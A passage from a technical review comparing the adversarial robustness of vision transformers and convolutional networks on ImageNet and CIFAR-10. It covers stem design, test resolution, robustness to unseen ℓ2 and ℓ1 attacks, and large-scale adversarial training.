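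Overlap alone explains little of the gain, and shrinking the grid gradually, with enough channels along the way, seems to matter more. In a separate test, Singh and colleagues attached stems with random weights to an otherwise trained ViT-S. The patch stem gave 39.2% robust accuracy and the four small convolutions gave 43.3%. Two 7×7 convolutions with a stride of 4 gave 40.3%, although each output draws on 31×31 pixels, as it does with the four small convolutions. Keeping the four layers but making the middle two narrower gave 41.1%.

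In ConvNeXt-T, the two-layer convolutional stem did better than the patch stem only when the whole network had first gone through standard training, which brought it to 47.5%. With random starting weights, it scored 46.2%, slightly below the patch stem's 46.5%. Singh and colleagues chose the two-layer stem mainly for its results under ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks.

### Earlier hybrids

Several transformers already contained convolutions. XCiT was one of them, and its lead over DeiT-S may be due to its convolutional stem alone. After 50 epochs with random crops, ViT-S with a convolutional stem reached 44.3%, compared with 41.8% for XCiT-S12. But the ViT started from trained weights and XCiT did not, so the convolutions inside XCiT's blocks may still be useful.

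Shao and colleagues had reached the opposite conclusion about convolutions in front of a transformer, because ViT-B/16 was less robust at a radius of 0.001 when it took its tokens from a ResNet. That comparison differs from the one by Singh and colleagues in three ways:

- **Training.** The networks of Shao and colleagues had only standard training, which does not penalize reliance on fine patterns as adversarial training does.
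- **Radius.** At the 4/255 that Singh and colleagues used, none of the networks in the earlier study would have kept any useful accuracy.
- **Size of the convolutional part.** According to Xiao and colleagues, the original hybrid ViT has 40 convolutional layers before its first attention block, most of a ResNet-50. The stem of Singh and colleagues has four.

The size of the convolutional part may matter even without adversarial training. A light convolutional stem slightly improved the accuracy under PGD attack of Mao and colleagues' DeiT-Ti, which had only standard training. Training the 40-layer hybrid on adversarial examples would separate the effect of its size from that of its training, but none of these teams did this.

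Shao and colleagues also cited T2T-ViT, but this evidence is mixed among networks trained on the same data. T2T-ViT-14 did much worse than DeiT-S (12.9% against 30.2%), but T2T-ViT-24 matched the larger DeiT-B (20.8% against 20.4%).

The other apparent contradiction is that adding a patch stem helped Croce and Hein's ResNet-50, while replacing the patch stem helped Singh and colleagues' networks. The results differ because the two teams started from different stems. Croce and Hein replaced a 7×7 convolution and max pooling with 4×4 patches, while Singh and colleagues replaced patches with convolutions that use no max pooling.

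One trial stem for ConvNeXt-T closely resembles the ResNet stem, but replaces the max pooling after the 7×7 convolution with a 3×3 convolution. It reached 47.6%, the best result in that test and about one percentage point above the patch stem. Since this stem also uses large overlapping filters, they don't explain the ResNet stem's weaker results. Max pooling is a more likely cause, though the two stems also differ in normalization and activation function. The results are compatible if the original ResNet stem is the worst of the three, the 4×4 patch stem is better, and a stack of convolutions is slightly better than the patch stem.

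### ViT and ConvNeXt by size

With convolutional stems in both families, Singh and colleagues obtained these accuracies under AutoAttack at 4/255, all with two attack steps in training:

| Parameters (ViT, ConvNeXt) | Epochs | ViT | ConvNeXt | ConvNeXt's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 and 29 million | 50 | 44.0% | 47.5% | 3.5 |
| 23 and 29 million | 300 | 48.08% | 49.46% | 1.4 |
| 40 and 50 million | 50 | 48.80% | 52.42% | 3.6 |
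| 87 and 89 million | 50 | 52.58% | 54.38% | 1.8 |
| 87 and 89 million | 250 | 54.66% | 56.14% | 1.5 |

ConvNeXt leads in every row, but its lead is smaller after longer training. The medium-sized pair is the least well matched, because its ConvNeXt has a quarter more parameters and its ViT was trained with a standard recipe that uses lighter augmentation. The models in the large pair are nearly equal in size, and the ConvNeXt uses about a tenth less computation.

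ConvNeXt's lead also appears at a larger radius. Singh and colleagues trained the small networks for another 25 epochs at 8/255, after which ConvNeXt-T had 29.6% robust accuracy and ViT-S had 28.2%. An XCiT-S that Debenedetti and colleagues had trained at that radius from the start had 25.0%. ConvNeXt-T did not keep its advantage over XCiT-S on CIFAR-10, where, after further adversarial training, ConvNeXt-T had 55.97% robust accuracy and XCiT-S had 56.14%.

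### Swin against ConvNeXt

Singh and colleagues lacked the computing budget to train Swin. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models*, trained both for up to 300 epochs with three attack steps. Their Swins and ConvNeXts have patch stems and are closely matched in size. On 1,000 images, AutoAttack left these accuracies:

| Parameters | Swin | ConvNeXt |
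|---|---|---|
| about 48 million | 55.6% | 54.3% |
| 84 million | 57.3% | 56.8% |
| about 188 million | 62.3% | 60.1% |

Here the transformer leads at every size. Singh and colleagues tested the two mid-sized networks on the standard 5,000 images and measured robust accuracy of 56.16% for Swin-B and 55.82% for ConvNeXt-B. Their own ConvNeXt-B with a convolutional stem reached 56.14% with considerably less adversarial training, and 56.28% when they added a third attack step to the training.

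The plain ViT did much worse in the study by Liu, Dong and colleagues, where ViT-B, about the same size as Swin-B, reached 49.7%. They conclude that modern design features matter rather than self-attention, and list patches as input, larger filters, and fewer activation and normalization layers. ConvNeXt comes close to Swin without attention, which supports their conclusion about self-attention. The list of features is more doubtful, because they didn't test the features one at a time. ViT-B also takes patches as input, yet it trails by seven points, and in Croce and Hein's short training runs, removing activation and normalization layers lowered robust accuracy.

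Swin and ConvNeXt, unlike ViT, also start with a fine grid and shrink it from stage to stage. This would explain why both do well, and why the isotropic ConvNeXt, which keeps a single coarse grid, does not match ConvNeXt-T. But ViT-B's low score is partly due to training. Liu, Dong and colleagues based their transformer recipe on Swin's, and Rebuffi and colleagues trained a ViT-B with an ordinary patch stem to 53.5%.

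### Test resolution

A network that trained on 224×224 images can also classify larger versions of the same pictures. One might expect this to help the attacker. The ℓ∞ limit on each pixel stays the same, but a 256×256 image has 31% more values to change. Singh and colleagues found that robust accuracy nevertheless rose, without any further training:

| Network with convolutional stem | At 224×224 | At its best resolution |
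|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 48.1% | 49.3% (288×288) |
| ConvNeXt-T | 49.5% | 50.8% (288×288) |
| ViT-B | 54.7% | 55.8% (256×256) |
| ConvNeXt-B | 56.1% | 57.3% (256×256) |

Clean accuracy also rose, by 1.0 point for ConvNeXt-B, so the larger image apparently helps the network more than the extra input values help the attacker. This net benefit shrinks at larger radii. At 8/255, ConvNeXt-B's robust accuracy rose from 30.4% to 31.0% at 256×256 but fell to 29.8% at 288×288.

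Both families gain about equally from higher resolution, so it does not change their order. But resolution matters when comparing results from different papers. For example, ViT-B at 256×256 is only 0.3 points behind ConvNeXt-B at 224×224.

### Whether a point or two can rank the families

If two of these networks have different outcomes on 15% of the 5,000 images, the sampling error of the difference between their scores is perhaps 0.55 points. ConvNeXt-B's lead of 1.5 points over ViT-B (74 images) is therefore probably not due to chance. The 0.3-point difference between Swin-B and ConvNeXt-B in the networks of Liu, Dong and colleagues (17 images) could easily be due to chance. The difference between that Swin-B and the ConvNeXt-B with a convolutional stem is a single image.

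Sampling is a smaller problem than training. Neither team reports repeated training runs for these networks, and how a network is trained changes the results by far more than two points. Liu, Dong and colleagues raised Swin-S from 48.7% to 55.6% with RandAugment, MixUp, label smoothing and averaging of the weights over time. MixUp alone added 5.2 points. Their Swin-B reaches 56.2%, compared with 48.1% for the version in the EasyRobust toolkit. A plain ViT-B trained by Rebuffi and colleagues reaches 53.5%, compared with 43.0% for EasyRobust's version.

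The recipe of Singh and colleagues may also suit ConvNeXt slightly better. It uses the same weight decay and label smoothing as ConvNeXt's designers did, and heavy augmentation helped ConvNeXt-T much more than ViT-S in short runs. Changing the weight decay and label smoothing hardly helped ViT-S, so any bias from those two settings is probably small.

With this recipe, ConvNeXt beats the plain ViT at all three sizes, which is consistent enough to take seriously. The lead does not extend to transformers in general, because Swin does at least as well as ConvNeXt when the same team trains both. Gaps of one or two points on ImageNet at 4/255 therefore cannot establish whether attention or convolution is more robust.

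## Robustness to attacks not used in training

A network trained against ℓ∞ perturbations can still fail against attacks bounded in a different norm, and here the architectures differ far more than they do in ℓ∞ tests. Bai and colleagues trained DeiT-S and ResNet-50 to almost equal ℓ∞ robustness. When Croce and Hein attacked the same two networks in ℓ2, DeiT-S kept 40.1% accuracy and ResNet-50 kept 15.6%. Replacing attention with convolution hardly changes such results, and the stem and the training recipe matter more.

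### Why ℓ∞ training leaves gaps

An ℓ∞ change of 4/255 can have an ℓ2 length of about 6.1, three times the usual ℓ2 limit of 2, but an ℓ2 attacker may concentrate the change on a few values. Spread evenly over k values, a change of length 2 alters each by 2/√k, which exceeds 4/255 whenever

$$k < \left(\frac{2}{4/255}\right)^2 \approx 16{,}256$$

or about 11% of the image. An attacker who picks 400 values can shift each by 25 grey levels, six times as much as the network ever met in training. For the ℓ1 limit of 75, the threshold is about 4,800 values, or 3% of the image.

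A unit that computes a weighted sum shows what ℓ∞ training can miss. The most that an attacker can shift the sum is ε‖w‖₁ under an ℓ∞ limit, ε‖w‖₂ under an ℓ2 limit and ε‖w‖∞ (the largest single weight) under an ℓ1 limit. Take two units whose absolute weights both add up to 1:

| Attack | Equal weights on all 150,528 values | Equal weights on 1,505 values |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞, 4/255 | 0.016 | 0.016 |
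| ℓ2, 2 | 0.005 | 0.052 |
| ℓ1, 75 | 0.0005 | 0.050 |

The two units are equally robust to ℓ∞ attacks, so ℓ∞ training favours neither. But the second is ten times as sensitive as the first to the ℓ2 attack and a hundred times as sensitive to the ℓ1 attack.

Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, tested the role of concentration by capping the change to any single value. With a total ℓ1 budget of 20, the ℓ1 version of APGD fooled a standard ResNet-50 on 89.0% of the images it had classified correctly, and on 85.0% with a cap of 4/255. Against an XCiT-S12 with ℓ∞ training, the same attack succeeded on 20.8% of images without a cap, and even a cap of 64/255 removed more than a twentieth of those successes. This is expected from the geometry, since the network was trained on small changes. A second attack, SLIDE, fooled XCiT-S12 on only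 6.0% of images, and a cap of 4/255 removed none of its successes, so it probably missed most of the concentrated examples.

ℓ1 attacks can also fail on standard transformers. APGD fooled ViT-B/16 on 63.5% of images without a cap and 78.8% with a cap of 32/255. A stricter limit can't really help an attacker, so the uncapped search had missed examples that existed.

### What the ℓ∞-trained networks withstand

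Croce and Hein ran six kinds of attack on 1,000 images. One was the attack on a single square, and the table below covers the other five. In two of these the attacker may recolour any 100 pixels, or a frame two pixels wide around the picture. All the networks had trained only on ℓ∞ examples at 4/255, and the figures are accuracies in per cent:

| Network | ℓ∞, 4/255 | ℓ2, 2 | ℓ1, 75 | 100 pixels | Frame |
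|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 with GELU (Bai and colleagues) | 36.7 | 15.6 | 3.1 | 5.7 | 19.7 |
| ResNet-50 with GELU (retrained) | 36.7 | 19.2 | 3.9 | 6.6 | 24.3 |
| WideResNet-50-2 | 38.2 | 20.2 | 4.1 | 5.1 | 19.7 |
| Modified ResNet-50 | 44.0 | 34.3 | 11.2 | 14.5 | 20.8 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 46.2 | 30.6 | 9.2 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| DeiT-S | 35.6 | 40.1 | 21.7 | 24.5 | 25.8 |
| XCiT-S12 | 41.7 | 45.3 | 22.2 | 20.8 | 21.6 |

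The two transformers are clearly the most robust to ℓ2 and ℓ1 attacks and to attacks that can recolour 100 pixels. ConvNeXt-T, the most robust network in ℓ∞, falls between them and the ordinary ResNets. The families differ little under the frame attack and the attacks on a single square. Weak attacks do not seem to explain the transformers' lead, because the full AutoAttack lowered the ℓ2 and ℓ1 figures by at most 0.3 points.

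The choice of optimizer explains little of the gap between DeiT-S and ResNet-50. Croce and Hein retrained a ResNet-50 with AdamW, the optimizer used for DeiT-S, and its robust accuracy against ℓ2 attacks was still only 19.2%.

### The stem and the dimension-reduction conjecture

Croce and Hein also measured ℓ2 accuracy in their short ablation from ResNet-50 to ConvNeXt-T. A patch stem alone raised it from 16.7% to 35.4% but lowered ℓ∞ accuracy by 0.7 points. No other single change to ResNet-50 raised ℓ2 accuracy by more than three points, and GELU alone lowered it to 13.6%.

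The later steps changed ℓ2 accuracy erratically. The inverted bottleneck lowered it by 10.4 points, removing activations and normalizations raised it by 8.1, and Layer Scale lowered it by 7.2. Each of these steps changed ℓ∞ accuracy by only about two points. ℓ∞ training apparently constrains ℓ2 robustness only loosely, so small ℓ2 differences between single training runs are weak evidence of a real difference.

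Croce and Hein conjecture that the patch stem helps because it acts as a kind of dimension reduction on separate groups of pixels. For any change x to d values,

$$\lVert x\rVert_\infty \le \lVert x\rVert_2 \le \sqrt{d}\,\lVert x\rVert_\infty$$

so the two norms are closer to each other when d is small. The factor √d is 388 for a whole image and about 7 for the 48 values in a 4×4 patch. If the stem compresses the input, ℓ∞ and ℓ2 attacks become more alike for the layers behind it, and training against one should help against the other.

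This explanation has two problems. First, ConvNeXt-T's patch stem doesn't literally reduce the dimension, since it turns the 48 values of each patch into 96 numbers. Second, if separate patches were what helped, overlapping filters should do worse, but Singh and colleagues found that they do better. After 300 epochs, replacing ConvNeXt-T's patches with two overlapping convolutions raised its accuracy from 38.0% to 48.4% against ℓ2 attacks and from 14.9% to 24.5% against ℓ1 attacks.

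They also tried other stems in shorter runs, attaching each new one with random weights to an otherwise trained ConvNeXt-T:

| Stem | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4 patches | 46.5% | 38.1% | 14.9% |
| One 7×7 convolution, stride 4 | 46.6% | 38.4% | 17.6% |
| 7×7 then 3×3, stride 2 each | 47.6% | 38.8% | 18.7% |
| 5×5 then 3×3, stride 2 each | 47.4% | 44.2% | 21.2% |
| 3×3 then 3×3, stride 2 each | 46.2% | 47.8% | 27.7% |

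Overlap alone makes almost no difference in ℓ2, as the first two rows show. Two 3×3 layers cover the same 7×7 region as a single 7×7 layer, yet they gain more than nine points. Small filters in the first layer seem to explain the gain, but the evidence is mixed. When Singh and colleagues put the last two networks through standard training first, the difference between them almost vanished. In ViT-S, stems with 7×7 filters did about as well in ℓ2 as a stack of 3×3 filters, and better in ℓ1. One of the 7×7 stems left ℓ∞ accuracy at 39% but raised ℓ1 accuracy from 16.5% to 33.2%.

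Singh and colleagues call the reason for these gains an open question. The example of the two units suggests that the stem may affect how narrowly a network's sensitivity is concentrated on particular pixels. Measuring how concentrated the input gradients are for each stem would be a fairly easy way to check.

### Pretraining and augmentation

The stem's effect also depends on training. These are ℓ2 accuracies from the four stages of Singh and colleagues' recipe:

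| Adversarial training | ConvNeXt-T, patch | ConvNeXt-T, convolutional | ViT-S, patch | ViT-S, convolutional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random start, random crops | 28.9% | 40.2% | 35.5% | 39.2% |
| Start from a standardly trained network | 42.4% | 42.4% | 34.5% | 47.1% |
| Heavy augmentation as well | 38.1% | 47.8% | 37.3% | 47.1% |
| 300 epochs instead of 50 | 38.0% | 48.4% | 37.5% | 50.4% |

With pretrained weights and only random crops, ConvNeXt-T did equally well with either stem. Heavy augmentation lowered its ℓ2 accuracy by 4.3 points with the patch stem but raised it by 5.4 points with the convolutional stem. The ten-point gain therefore comes from combining the convolutional stem with heavy augmentation. A good training recipe can also provide much of the same benefit without that stem. Debenedetti and colleagues trained a ConvNeXt-T with an ordinary patch stem using their light recipe,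 and it kept 45.3% accuracy under ℓ2 attacks and 21.8% under ℓ1 attacks.

The weakness of the classic ResNet-50 is more persistent. Singh and colleagues tested versions from two teams on 5,000 images, and their accuracy was 18.2% and 18.9% under ℓ2 attacks and below 4% under ℓ1 attacks.

### What is left for attention

After 300 epochs, ViT-S and isotropic ConvNeXt-S, its convolutional counterpart, are nearly level under attacks that neither had met:

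| Stem | Token mixer | ℓ2 | ℓ1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | Attention | 37.5% | 15.1% |
| Patch | Convolution | 36.6% | 14.9% |
| Convolutional | Attention | 50.4% | 26.7% |
| Convolutional | Convolution | 49.2% | 27.8% |

At this size, then, attention explains almost none of the 24-point gap between DeiT-S and ResNet-50. Larger networks are harder to interpret. With convolutional stems in both families, Singh and colleagues obtained these figures:

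| Networks | ℓ2, ViT | ℓ2, ConvNeXt | ℓ1, ViT | ℓ1, ConvNeXt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S, ConvNeXt-T (300 epochs) | 50.4% | 48.4% | 26.7% | 24.5% |
| ViT-M, ConvNeXt-S (50 epochs) | 50.6% | 50.9% | 28.1% | 25.6% |
| ViT-B, ConvNeXt-B (250 epochs) | 56.3% | 49.1% | 32.1% | 23.3% |

ViT-B leads ConvNeXt-B by seven points in ℓ2 and nearly nine in ℓ1, although it trails slightly in ℓ∞. Part of the ℓ2 lead developed between 50 and 250 epochs of training, when ViT-B gained 1.9 points in ℓ2 and ConvNeXt-B lost 0.9, even though ConvNeXt-B's ℓ∞ accuracy rose.

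ViT-B's lead may come from its single coarse grid of tokens rather than from attention. Swin-B also uses attention but shrinks its grid in stages, as ConvNeXt does. The version from Liu, Dong and colleagues kept 47.9% accuracy against ℓ2 attacks and 23.9% against ℓ1 attacks, much closer to ConvNeXt-B than to ViT-B. An isotropic ConvNeXt of the same size would show whether the grid explains the lead, but Singh and colleagues trained only a small one.

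A much larger ViT does far better against the same unseen attacks. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) trained ViT-g, which has about a billion parameters, only on ℓ∞ examples. It beat the previous records for ℓ∞-trained networks by 14.2 points in ℓ2 and 12.9 in ℓ1. Its robust accuracy, as published with the weights, is 71.0% in ℓ∞, 70.4% in ℓ2 and 46.7% in ℓ1. The last stage of training used images of 336×336 pixels. If the tests did too, the ℓ2 comparison somewhat overstates the network's advantage, because a fixed ℓ2 limit of 2 then allows a third less change per pixel value than at 224×224.

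### Twenty architectures on small images

The widest comparison is by Liu, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring the Relationship between Architectural Design and Adversarially Robust Generalization*. They trained 20 architectures on CIFAR-10 with one recipe, using ℓ∞ examples at 8/255, and attacked them at 8/255 in ℓ∞, 1.5 in ℓ2 and 40 in ℓ1. Worst-case accuracy counts an image only if the network withstands every attack. A selection of the results, in per cent:

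| Network | Clean | ℓ∞, AutoAttack | ℓ2, PGD | ℓ1, PGD | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PVTv2 | 76.0 | 38.2 | 35.8 | 46.1 | 33.5 |
| CoAtNet | 77.7 | 39.9 | 33.8 | 42.3 | 32.2 |
| ViT | 78.8 | 38.0 | 30.9 | 39.3 | 29.2 |
| MLP-Mixer | 62.9 | 31.8 | 29.3 | 36.5 | 27.4 |
| PoolFormer | 73.7 | 38.9 | 28.8 | 34.3 | 27.4 |
| VGG | 84.3 | 41.7 | 26.8 | 31.5 | 25.3 |
| Swin | 80.4 | 41.3 | 26.6 | 30.5 | 25.0 |
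| ResNet | 87.9 | 45.4 | 17.5 | 15.9 | 14.3 |
| CvT | 73.8 | 33.7 | 12.8 | 9.3 | 8.8 |

PVTv2 is a transformer whose token grid shrinks in stages. CoAtNet uses convolutions in its early stages and attention in its later ones, and CvT also mixes the two. Liu, Tang and colleagues conclude that transformers' robustness often carries over to new attacks, while convolutional networks overfit to the ℓ∞ attack. The averages support this conclusion, but there are important exceptions. MLP-Mixer and PoolFormer, which have no attention, do better than every convolutional network, VGG does slightly better than Swin, and the hybrid CvT comes last.

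Attention does not appear to explain most of CoAtNet's advantage over ResNet. CoAtNet's worst-case accuracy was 30.3% with attention in the last three of its four stages and 27.6% with convolutions in all four. The all-convolution version's accuracy was still almost twice ResNet's.

The other experiment reduced PVTv2's patches from 4×4 pixels to single pixels. Clean accuracy rose to 87.5% and ℓ∞ accuracy to 46.6%, but ℓ2 accuracy fell to 23.5% and ℓ1 accuracy to 24.8%. With the smaller patches, the transformer's results resembled a ResNet's on every measure. Coarse patches seem to lower clean and ℓ∞ accuracy but improve robustness to other attacks, at least on 32×32-pixel images.

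Liu, Tang and colleagues explain their ranking by sparse weights, meaning that most of a network's weights are close to zero. They start from a bound on Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a family of classifiers can fit random labels. A lower value promises a smaller gap between training and test results. For linear classifiers whose weights have an ℓp norm of at most Θ,

$$R(\hat{F}) \le R(F) + \epsilon\,\Theta\,\frac{d^{\,1-1/p}}{\sqrt{n}}$$

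where R(F̂) is the complexity under attack, R(F) the complexity without one, d the number of input values and n the number of training images. The factor containing d is 55 for CIFAR-10 when p = 2 and falls to 1 when p = 1. A limit on the ℓ1 norm also pushes weights towards zero. They extend the argument to a simplified transformer block and find that the attention weights in CoAtNet are sparser than its convolution weights.

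The bound does not fit the problem well because it concerns the ℓ∞ attack used in training. In a linear model, the factor with d arises because such an attack can shift the output by ε‖w‖₁. The ResNets did better than the transformers under that attack. The effect of an ℓ1 attack depends on the largest weight, so setting other weights to zero does not protect against it.

The measurements are also mixed. Liu, Tang and colleagues measured the share of weights smaller than 1% of the largest weight, which is 0.65 for ViT, 0.63 for PVTv2 and 0.41 for CoAtNet, the three best networks in the table. But the share is 0.21 for CvT, the worst network, and only 0.12 for VGG, which did far better than CvT. Using an ℓ1 penalty to make a ResNet's weights sparser raised its worst-case accuracy by only about two points.

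On the full ImageNet, the gap was smaller. ViT had a worst-case accuracy of 24.8% and ResNet 20.1%, and 95% of ViT's weights were near zero, compared with 92% of ResNet's. Liu, Tang and colleagues think this suggests that more varied data makes both networks sparser and so more robust to new attacks. It is hard to tell whether this is right from only two networks and two datasets that differ in many other ways.

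## Larger models and datasets since 2023

Up to 2023, the most robust ImageNet networks had at most about 200 million parameters and were adversarially trained on ImageNet's 1.3 million photographs. At that scale, the best Swin and the best ConvNeXt differ by about one percentage point in robust accuracy. Giant ViTs trained on web images have since scored more than ten points higher. ConvNeXt has also been trained on web images, but the network was smaller and the training method suits ViTs better.

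### The ImageNet ranking

*RobustBench*, by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, provides a ranked list of downloadable networks that covers most of its leaderboard. The list's newest ImageNet entries date from 2024. In August 2025, the research software catalogue Ecosyste.ms listed the project's last code change as March 31 of that year.

Three of the methods near the top need a short introduction. MIMIR uses masked pretraining, in which a network learns to fill in hidden parts of images. MeanSparse alters a network that has already finished training, and MixedNUTS combines the outputs of two networks. These are the first seven entries at 4/255:

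| Network | Method or team | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-L | MIMIR | 78.62% | 59.68% |
| Swin-L | Liu, Dong and colleagues | 78.92% | 59.56% |
| Swin-L | MeanSparse | 78.80% | 58.92% |
| ConvNeXt V2-L and Swin-L | MixedNUTS | 81.48% | 58.50% |
| ConvNeXt-L | Liu, Dong and colleagues | 78.02% | 58.48% |
| ConvNeXt-L | MeanSparse | 77.92% | 58.22% |
| ConvNeXt-L, convolutional stem | Singh and colleagues | 77.00% | 57.70% |

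The two networks from Liu, Dong and colleagues allow the fairest comparison. Both were trained on ImageNet alone and have just under 200 million parameters, and Wang, Li and colleagues count about 5.3×10¹⁹ training operations for each. Swin-L leads by 1.1 points, or 54 of the 5,000 images, which is about twice the likely sampling error. Changing the test resolution can have as large an effect. The ConvNeXt-L with a convolutional stem rises from 57.7% to 59.4% when tested on images of 320×320 pixels, which matches Swin-L at the usual 224×224.

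The best ResNet-based model on the list is RaWideResNet-101-2, a modified wide ResNet with 48.94% robust accuracy. The list has no plain ViT larger than ViT-B, and Wang, Li and colleagues saw room for improvement in larger ones.

### How to make giant ViTs affordable

Wang and colleagues' method, AdvXL, divides adversarial training into two stages. The long first stage uses small images and weak attacks, which need less computation than the full-size images and three attack steps of the short second stage. Shrinking an image from 224×224 to 112×112 pixels leaves a ViT-B/16 with 49 patches instead of 196, so each pass takes about a quarter of the computation.

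They also tried hiding part of the image, since a ViT can skip hidden patches. The table shows ViT-B/16 after both stages, with ImageNet as the only data. PGD-20 is PGD with 20 steps at 4/255:

| Images in the first stage | Relative computation | Clean | PGD-20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 224×224 | 1 | 75.5% | 54.5% |
| Shrunk to 160×160 | 0.5 | 74.7% | 53.9% |
| Shrunk to 112×112 | 0.25 | 73.0% | 52.5% |
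| Shrunk to 96×96 | 0.18 | 70.0% | 49.9% |
| One large block kept, 75% hidden | 0.25 | 70.6% | 49.3% |
| Random 75% of patches hidden | 0.25 | 67.3% | 46.5% |

Shrinking the images works best, presumably because a small image still shows the whole object. The second stage is essential, because without it the network trained at 112×112 has only 39.3% accuracy under attack on full-size images. Using the same computation for a longer first stage gave much worse results.

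The first stage can also use a weaker attack, since one step of PGD led to the same final 52.5% as three steps, with half the computation. In the second stage, however, using a single step lowered the result to 50.6%.

The savings grow for larger networks, which can be pretrained on even smaller images. ViT-H/14, the "huge" size with 14×14-pixel patches, was pretrained on 84×84-pixel images, which have 36 patches instead of 256. Pretraining also used two attack steps instead of three, which reduced the passes per image from four to three. Each image therefore took about a tenth of the computation of full adversarial training.

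### Training on captions instead of labels

Web images come with captions, not with labels from a fixed list of classes. Wang and colleagues therefore borrowed from CLIP, a method that trains an image encoder and a text encoder together so that a picture and its caption get similar vectors. They kept a finished text encoder frozen and trained only the image encoder, on the loss

$$L = -\frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\log\frac{e^{\,t_i\cdot v_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{\,t_i\cdot v_j/\tau}} + \log\frac{e^{\,v_i\cdot t_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{\,v_i\cdot t_j/\tau}}\right)$$

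where v_i and t_i are the vectors of image i and its caption, scaled to length 1, n is the number of pairs in the batch and τ is a learned temperature. The first fraction is the probability of picking the right image for a caption, and the second is the probability of picking the right caption for an image. The attacker changes the pixels to raise this loss, which pushes the image's vector away from its own caption and towards the others. The size of the text encoder made no difference. With three sizes, a ViT-L had between 62.2% and 62.3% accuracy under PGD-20.

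### What size and data each add

Besides ImageNet, the team used ImageNet-21k (13 million labelled images), LAION-400M (400 million captioned images) and DataComp-1B (about 1.3 billion). "Images seen" counts repeats and covers the first stage only:

| Network | Added data | Images seen | Operations (10¹⁹) | Clean | PGD-20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | none | 256 million | 0.5 | 73.0% | 52.5% |
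| ViT-L/16 | none | 256 million | 1.7 | 74.8% | 54.7% |
| ViT-H/14 | none | 256 million | 5.7 | 76.5% | 54.9% |
| ViT-L/16 | ImageNet-21k | 256 million | 1.7 | 75.8% | 56.1% |
| ViT-L/16 | ImageNet-21k | 789 million | 3.4 | 77.2% | 58.3% |
| ViT-H/14 | ImageNet-21k | 789 million | 8.1 | 79.0% | 60.5% |
| ViT-L/16 | LAION-400M | 2.56 billion | 8.8 | 80.5% | 62.2% |
| ViT-H/14 | DataComp-1B | 5.12 billion | 38.6 | 83.3% | 68.2% |

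On ImageNet alone, going from ViT-L to ViT-H more than triples the computation but adds only 0.2 points. With ImageNet-21k the same step adds 2.2 points, so large networks seem to need more data to benefit from their size. More varied images also help by themselves. ViT-L gained 1.4 points from ImageNet-21k without processing more images in total, and another 2.2 from training longer on that dataset. Earlier teams that used ImageNet-21k only for standard pretraining had found no clear benefit from it.

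ViT-L trained on LAION-400M scored 1.7 points higher than the larger ViT-H trained on ImageNet-21k, with almost the same amount of computation. This suggests that, at that level of computation, the extra images helped more than the extra parameters. The last row changes the network, dataset and training length all at once, so how much each contributed to its 68.2% is unknown.

A final training stage at 336×336 pixels brought ViT-H to 69.8% accuracy under AutoAttack. ViT-g reached 71.0% with 60% more computation than ViT-H. Both have a clean accuracy of 83.9%. ViT-g is 11.4 points more accurate under AutoAttack than the Swin-L from Liu, Dong and colleagues, but took about 12 times as much computation to train. Neither ViT-H nor ViT-g is on the RobustBench list.

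Test resolution explains little of ViT-g's lead against ℓ2 and ℓ1 attacks, because Singh and colleagues had also tested the previous record holder, a ConvNeXt-L, on larger images (320×320). That model scored 56.2% against ℓ2 attacks and 33.8% against ℓ1 attacks.

### ConvNeXt with the same data

Wang and colleagues also trained two ConvNeXts with their two-stage recipe:

| Networks | Added data | Clean, ViT | Clean, ConvNeXt | PGD-20, ViT | PGD-20, ConvNeXt |
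|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 and ConvNeXt-B | none | 73.0% | 73.9% | 52.5% | 54.2% |
| ViT-L/16 and ConvNeXt-L | LAION-400M | 80.5% | 77.9% | 62.2% | 58.5% |

As scale increases, ConvNeXt goes from a lead of 1.7 points over ViTs to a deficit of 3.7. The researchers describe this reversal as a diminishing advantage, and they chose ViTs for the largest runs because of it.

The two networks in the second pair were trained on the same data, but they are much less well matched in size and computation than the first pair. ViT-L has about 300 million parameters and ConvNeXt-L has 198 million. Judging by the totals that Wang and colleagues report, a full-size image takes about 60 billion operations in ViT-L and 34 billion in ConvNeXt-L.

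Computation may not be the only factor. If ConvNeXt-L saw as many images as ViT-L, its training took about 5×10¹⁹ operations. ViT-L reached nearly the same accuracy (58.3%) on ImageNet-21k with 3.4×10¹⁹ operations.

The small images used in the first stage of training are a likelier handicap. ConvNeXt shrinks its grid 32-fold, so a 112×112 image becomes 3×3 positions, and the 7×7 filters in the network's last stage then mostly cover empty padding. Wang and colleagues gave up on training Swin because of a closely related problem with its 7×7 attention windows, which no longer fitted the grid.

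The ranking supports this suspicion. The ConvNeXt-L from Liu, Dong and colleagues, trained on full-size images from ImageNet alone with about the same computation, has 58.48% accuracy under AutoAttack. The version trained with 400 million extra images has 58.5% under PGD-20, an easier test. The web data apparently didn't make this network more robust, and the training recipe is a more plausible reason than the data itself. However, ConvNeXt-B beat ViT-B with the same small images, so the handicap can't be severe in every setting.

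The 71.0% result shows that ViTs scale well under adversarial training, but it is not yet known whether convolutional networks would scale as well. Finding out would require training a ConvNeXt on web images, at a resolution that suits it and with a model that uses as much compute as ViT-L.

### Add-ons that work on both families

MeanSparse replaces feature values close to their average with the average itself. A perturbation that only moves a feature slightly around its average then has no effect on later layers. The operator is placed next to the activation functions, so it works in both Swin and ConvNeXt models, and it needs no new adversarial training.

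Unfortunately, an operator that is flat around the average also has a zero gradient there, which misleads gradient attacks. RobustBench therefore lists a second result for some entries, from an attack that keeps the operator but replaces its gradient with a usable substitute:

| Network without MeanSparse | Dataset | AutoAttack | With MeanSparse, AutoAttack | With MeanSparse, adapted attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
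| WideResNet-94-16 | CIFAR-10 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
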